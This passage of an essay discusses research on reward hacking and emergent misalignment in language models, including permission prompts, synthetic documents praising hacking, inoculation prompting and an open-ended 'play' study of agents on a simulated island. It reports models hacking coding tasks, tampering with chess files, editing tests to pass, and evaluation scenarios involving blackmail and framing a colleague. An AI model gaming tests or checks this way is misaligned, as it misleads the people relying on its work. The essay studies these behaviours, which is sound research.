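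They then looked for misbehaviour in other settings. In one, the model learns that a company is about to install a system that can detect misaligned AI, and receives information it could use for blackmail to stop the installation. In another, the model works as a trading assistant and could gain a larger role at the firm by framing a colleague for breaking the law. An automated auditor also held long conversations with the model and scored its conduct.

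Jose and Stastny trained the model five times in each condition. Without permission to hack, the model became more misaligned as it learned to hack. With permission, it hacked too, but its misalignment scores were very close to those of models that had never learned to hack. The account based on games predicts this result, since the exploits were the same and only the instructions differed.

Jose and Stastny mention another team's open replication of this result, which found no measurable benefit from such prompts on the models it tested. They also report that more complex kinds of bad behaviour seem to need more specific prompts. An account based on games can explain this, because permission to take back one move does not cover adding a second queen, but other accounts can explain it too.

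### A model that believes hacking is fine

Jose and Stastny's main experiment challenges the account more strongly. Before training the model on the exploitable coding tasks, they tried to convince it that reward hacking was acceptable, rather than giving it permission during that training. They wrote about 56,000 synthetic documents, such as imitation news articles, explaining that hacking helps developers find and repair weaknesses, and trained the model on these first.

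The documents seemed to work. The model spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended this view in debates and rated its own hacks more positively than the original model did. But when it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than a model that had not seen the documents.

| Model that learned to hack | Misalignment |
|---|---|
| With permission in the prompt | Close to a model that never hacked |
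| With neither permission nor documents | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| With documents praising hacking | 0.37 to 0.55 |

The ranges give the lowest and highest scores from separate training runs. They do not overlap, and a gap this clear would be unlikely to arise by chance even with so few runs.

If the model's opinion about hacking determined what it learned from hacking, the documents should have protected it. A defender of the games-based account could answer that an opinion about hacking does not amount to permission to hack. Reading a hundred articles in praise of boxing does not permit someone to hit a stranger in the street. Permission has to come from a person with authority over the activity, on the occasion in question, and the documents gave the model only a general view of hacking.

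This distinction is reasonable, but one result does not fit it. The researchers also tried permissive prompts on the model that had been given the documents, and one worked unreliably. That model had both permission and an opinion that agreed with the permission, so on this account it should have been the easiest to protect.

Jose and Stastny prefer an explanation based on associations. They think ordinary training text already links reward hacking with bad conduct, and that their documents may have strengthened this link instead of breaking it. To test whether documents could create a new link, they wrote another set, in which reward hackers prefer consequentialist ethics, the view that only results make acts right or wrong. Models trained on these documents did become more consequentialist when they learned to hack. So the documents could shape what a model learned from hacking, but they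 did not override the associations it already had.

### Surprise instead of permission

The strongest rival explanation, which does not involve rules, is that training changes a model more when its examples are surprising. If a prompt already makes a kind of behaviour likely, examples of it put less pressure on the model to change how it behaves in general. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Tan and colleagues, proposes this explanation and illustrates it with a model trained on answers that are always in Spanish and capital letters. When the training prompt includes "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to use capitals but still answers in English.

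Nobody had forbidden the model to speak Spanish, so the prompt did not release it from a rule. The prompt's effect still looks much like that of permission to hack. A single explanation for both cases is simpler than one that covers only rules and needs a second for the Spanish.

The wording of other successful prompts also supports the idea that protection comes from making the bad behaviour unsurprising. In another paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) changed their training prompts to ask outright for the bad behaviour, such as code that works on the given tests but fails on other inputs. Models trained this way learned less of the behaviour and kept most of the desired abilities. Prompts that drew out more of the behaviour before training also gave better protection, as one would expect if this idea were right.

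A request can be a kind of permission, so these results could still fit the account based on games. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines, is harder to fit. Earlier work found that adding it during training on insecure code reduced misalignment in standard tests. Calling somebody evil does not permit them to write insecure code. If anything, it makes the code look like part of a larger pattern of wrongdoing, so under the account we would expect more misalignment.

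That experiment also suggests that inoculation can hide misalignment without preventing it. The inoculated model misbehaved again under some other system prompts, although those prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained with secure code. Perhaps it had learned to misbehave when instructions resembled those in its training. One of the test prompts was the training prompt, an open request for malice, but the others were different prompts. Riché and Warncke (2026) studied seven inoculation setups in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* and warn that researchers can misread their results when training and test prompts differ.

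If this explanation is right, a model trained with permission to hack may have tied its bad habits to the permission. On an account based on games, that is partly acceptable. Boxers who are gentle outside the ring have tied their violence to a setting, and nobody thinks worse of them for it. But the model's bad habits should not return just because a prompt resembles the permission, as a boxer should not start punching in the street because somebody sounds like a referee.

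The evidence so far supports the claim that the instructions around an exploit can change what else a model learns from it, but it does not yet show that permission itself causes the change. A more direct test would use a prompt that makes hacking expected while still forbidding it, for example by telling the model that most models cheat on these tasks and that users hate it. This prompt should protect the model about as well as a permissive one if surprise explains the effect, and much less if the account based on games is right.

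### Whether a machine can play

To be a player in Suits's sense, an agent would also have to accept rules just because they make an activity possible. Sceptics argue that no present machine can do this, because players have thoughts and wishes about the game, while a computer only manipulates symbols and at best imitates a player. If the sceptics are right, machines cannot cheat in the full sense either, because cheating also requires such thoughts and wishes. The language models that tampered with chess files would then belong in the same category as the boat.

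This argument depends on a general view about machines and minds, and examples from games are unlikely to show whether that view is correct. Researchers can still test whether machines behave as players do when nobody gives them a goal.

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) placed each of thirteen AI agents alone on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent ran for thirty hours on Claude Opus 4.7, a language model with no special training for the island. The island reset every hour, and the agent kept only its own written notes. The researchers gave it no task, score or reward, but they described it as naturally curious and easily bored, and a program prompted it to continue whenever it stopped.

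The agents climbed, built towers, drew pictures with the cubes and invented versions of basketball and bowling. Some made things needlessly hard for themselves. One agent put eight cubes around a monument that it called a cathedral and tried to circle it by jumping from cube to cube without touching the ground. Walking would have been easier, and nothing on the island rewarded jumping. Cloos and colleagues connect this behaviour with Suits's lusory attitude.

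Another agent had recorded a "50-cycle juggling marathon". When it checked the record, it found that each cycle had been too short for a real catch and that it had been picking the cube up again before the cube could fly. The agent cancelled the record and tried again under stricter conditions.

This is close to the opposite of reward hacking. The first attempt literally satisfied the agent's own objective, but the agent rejected it because it missed the point. A golfer who reports her own foul when nobody else saw it behaves similarly.

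One could object that the researchers asked for something like this by describing the agents as curious, but the instruction did not mention juggling or any limit on how to do it. Suits's definition also allows any reason for wanting an activity, so an agent that juggles because somebody told it to be curious could still have the lusory attitude if it accepts the limits on juggling for the sake of juggling.

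It is harder to know whether the agent had that reason. It may have cancelled the record because the record was false, though that would explain the second attempt less easily than the cancellation. Or the model may have learned from human writing how honest players talk and act, and continued in the same style. Cloos and colleagues argue that memorised examples cannot explain everything the agents did, because the agents learned facts about an unfamiliar island and used them later. But an agent can do that and still copy its attitude to rules from people.

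Cloos and colleagues describe the behaviour but don't claim to know what mechanism produces it or whether the agents enjoyed anything. They also used a language model to compare episodes with examples of human play, and over the first ten hours, agents running on Opus scored about five times as high as agents running on Haiku, a smaller model. This shows that more capable models produce more behaviour that resembles play, but it cannot show why they keep their rules, just as an onlooker could not tell Suits's two rescuers apart by watching them leave the pistol alone.

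On the island, six agents also discovered that a block flies much higher if they throw it in the middle of a jump, which the designers had not known their simulator allowed. Elsewhere this would have looked like an exploit, but the agents had no objective at the time, so there was none to game. Later, the researchers asked agents to throw a block onto the highest point without climbing any platform. One agent that knew the trick did this in 60 seconds, but took 19 minutes after the researchers deleted every mention of the trick from its notes. The trick broke neither the ban on climbing platforms nor the laws of the simulated world, and the researchers counted it as a discovery.

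The agents on the island chose their own rules, could drop them at any time and had nothing to gain by cheating. The models that hacked METR's tasks were working under someone else's rules, and their training had probably rewarded high scores on similar tasks. So an agent might cancel a juggling record that nobody else cared about and still edit Maya's tests when her program would not pass them.
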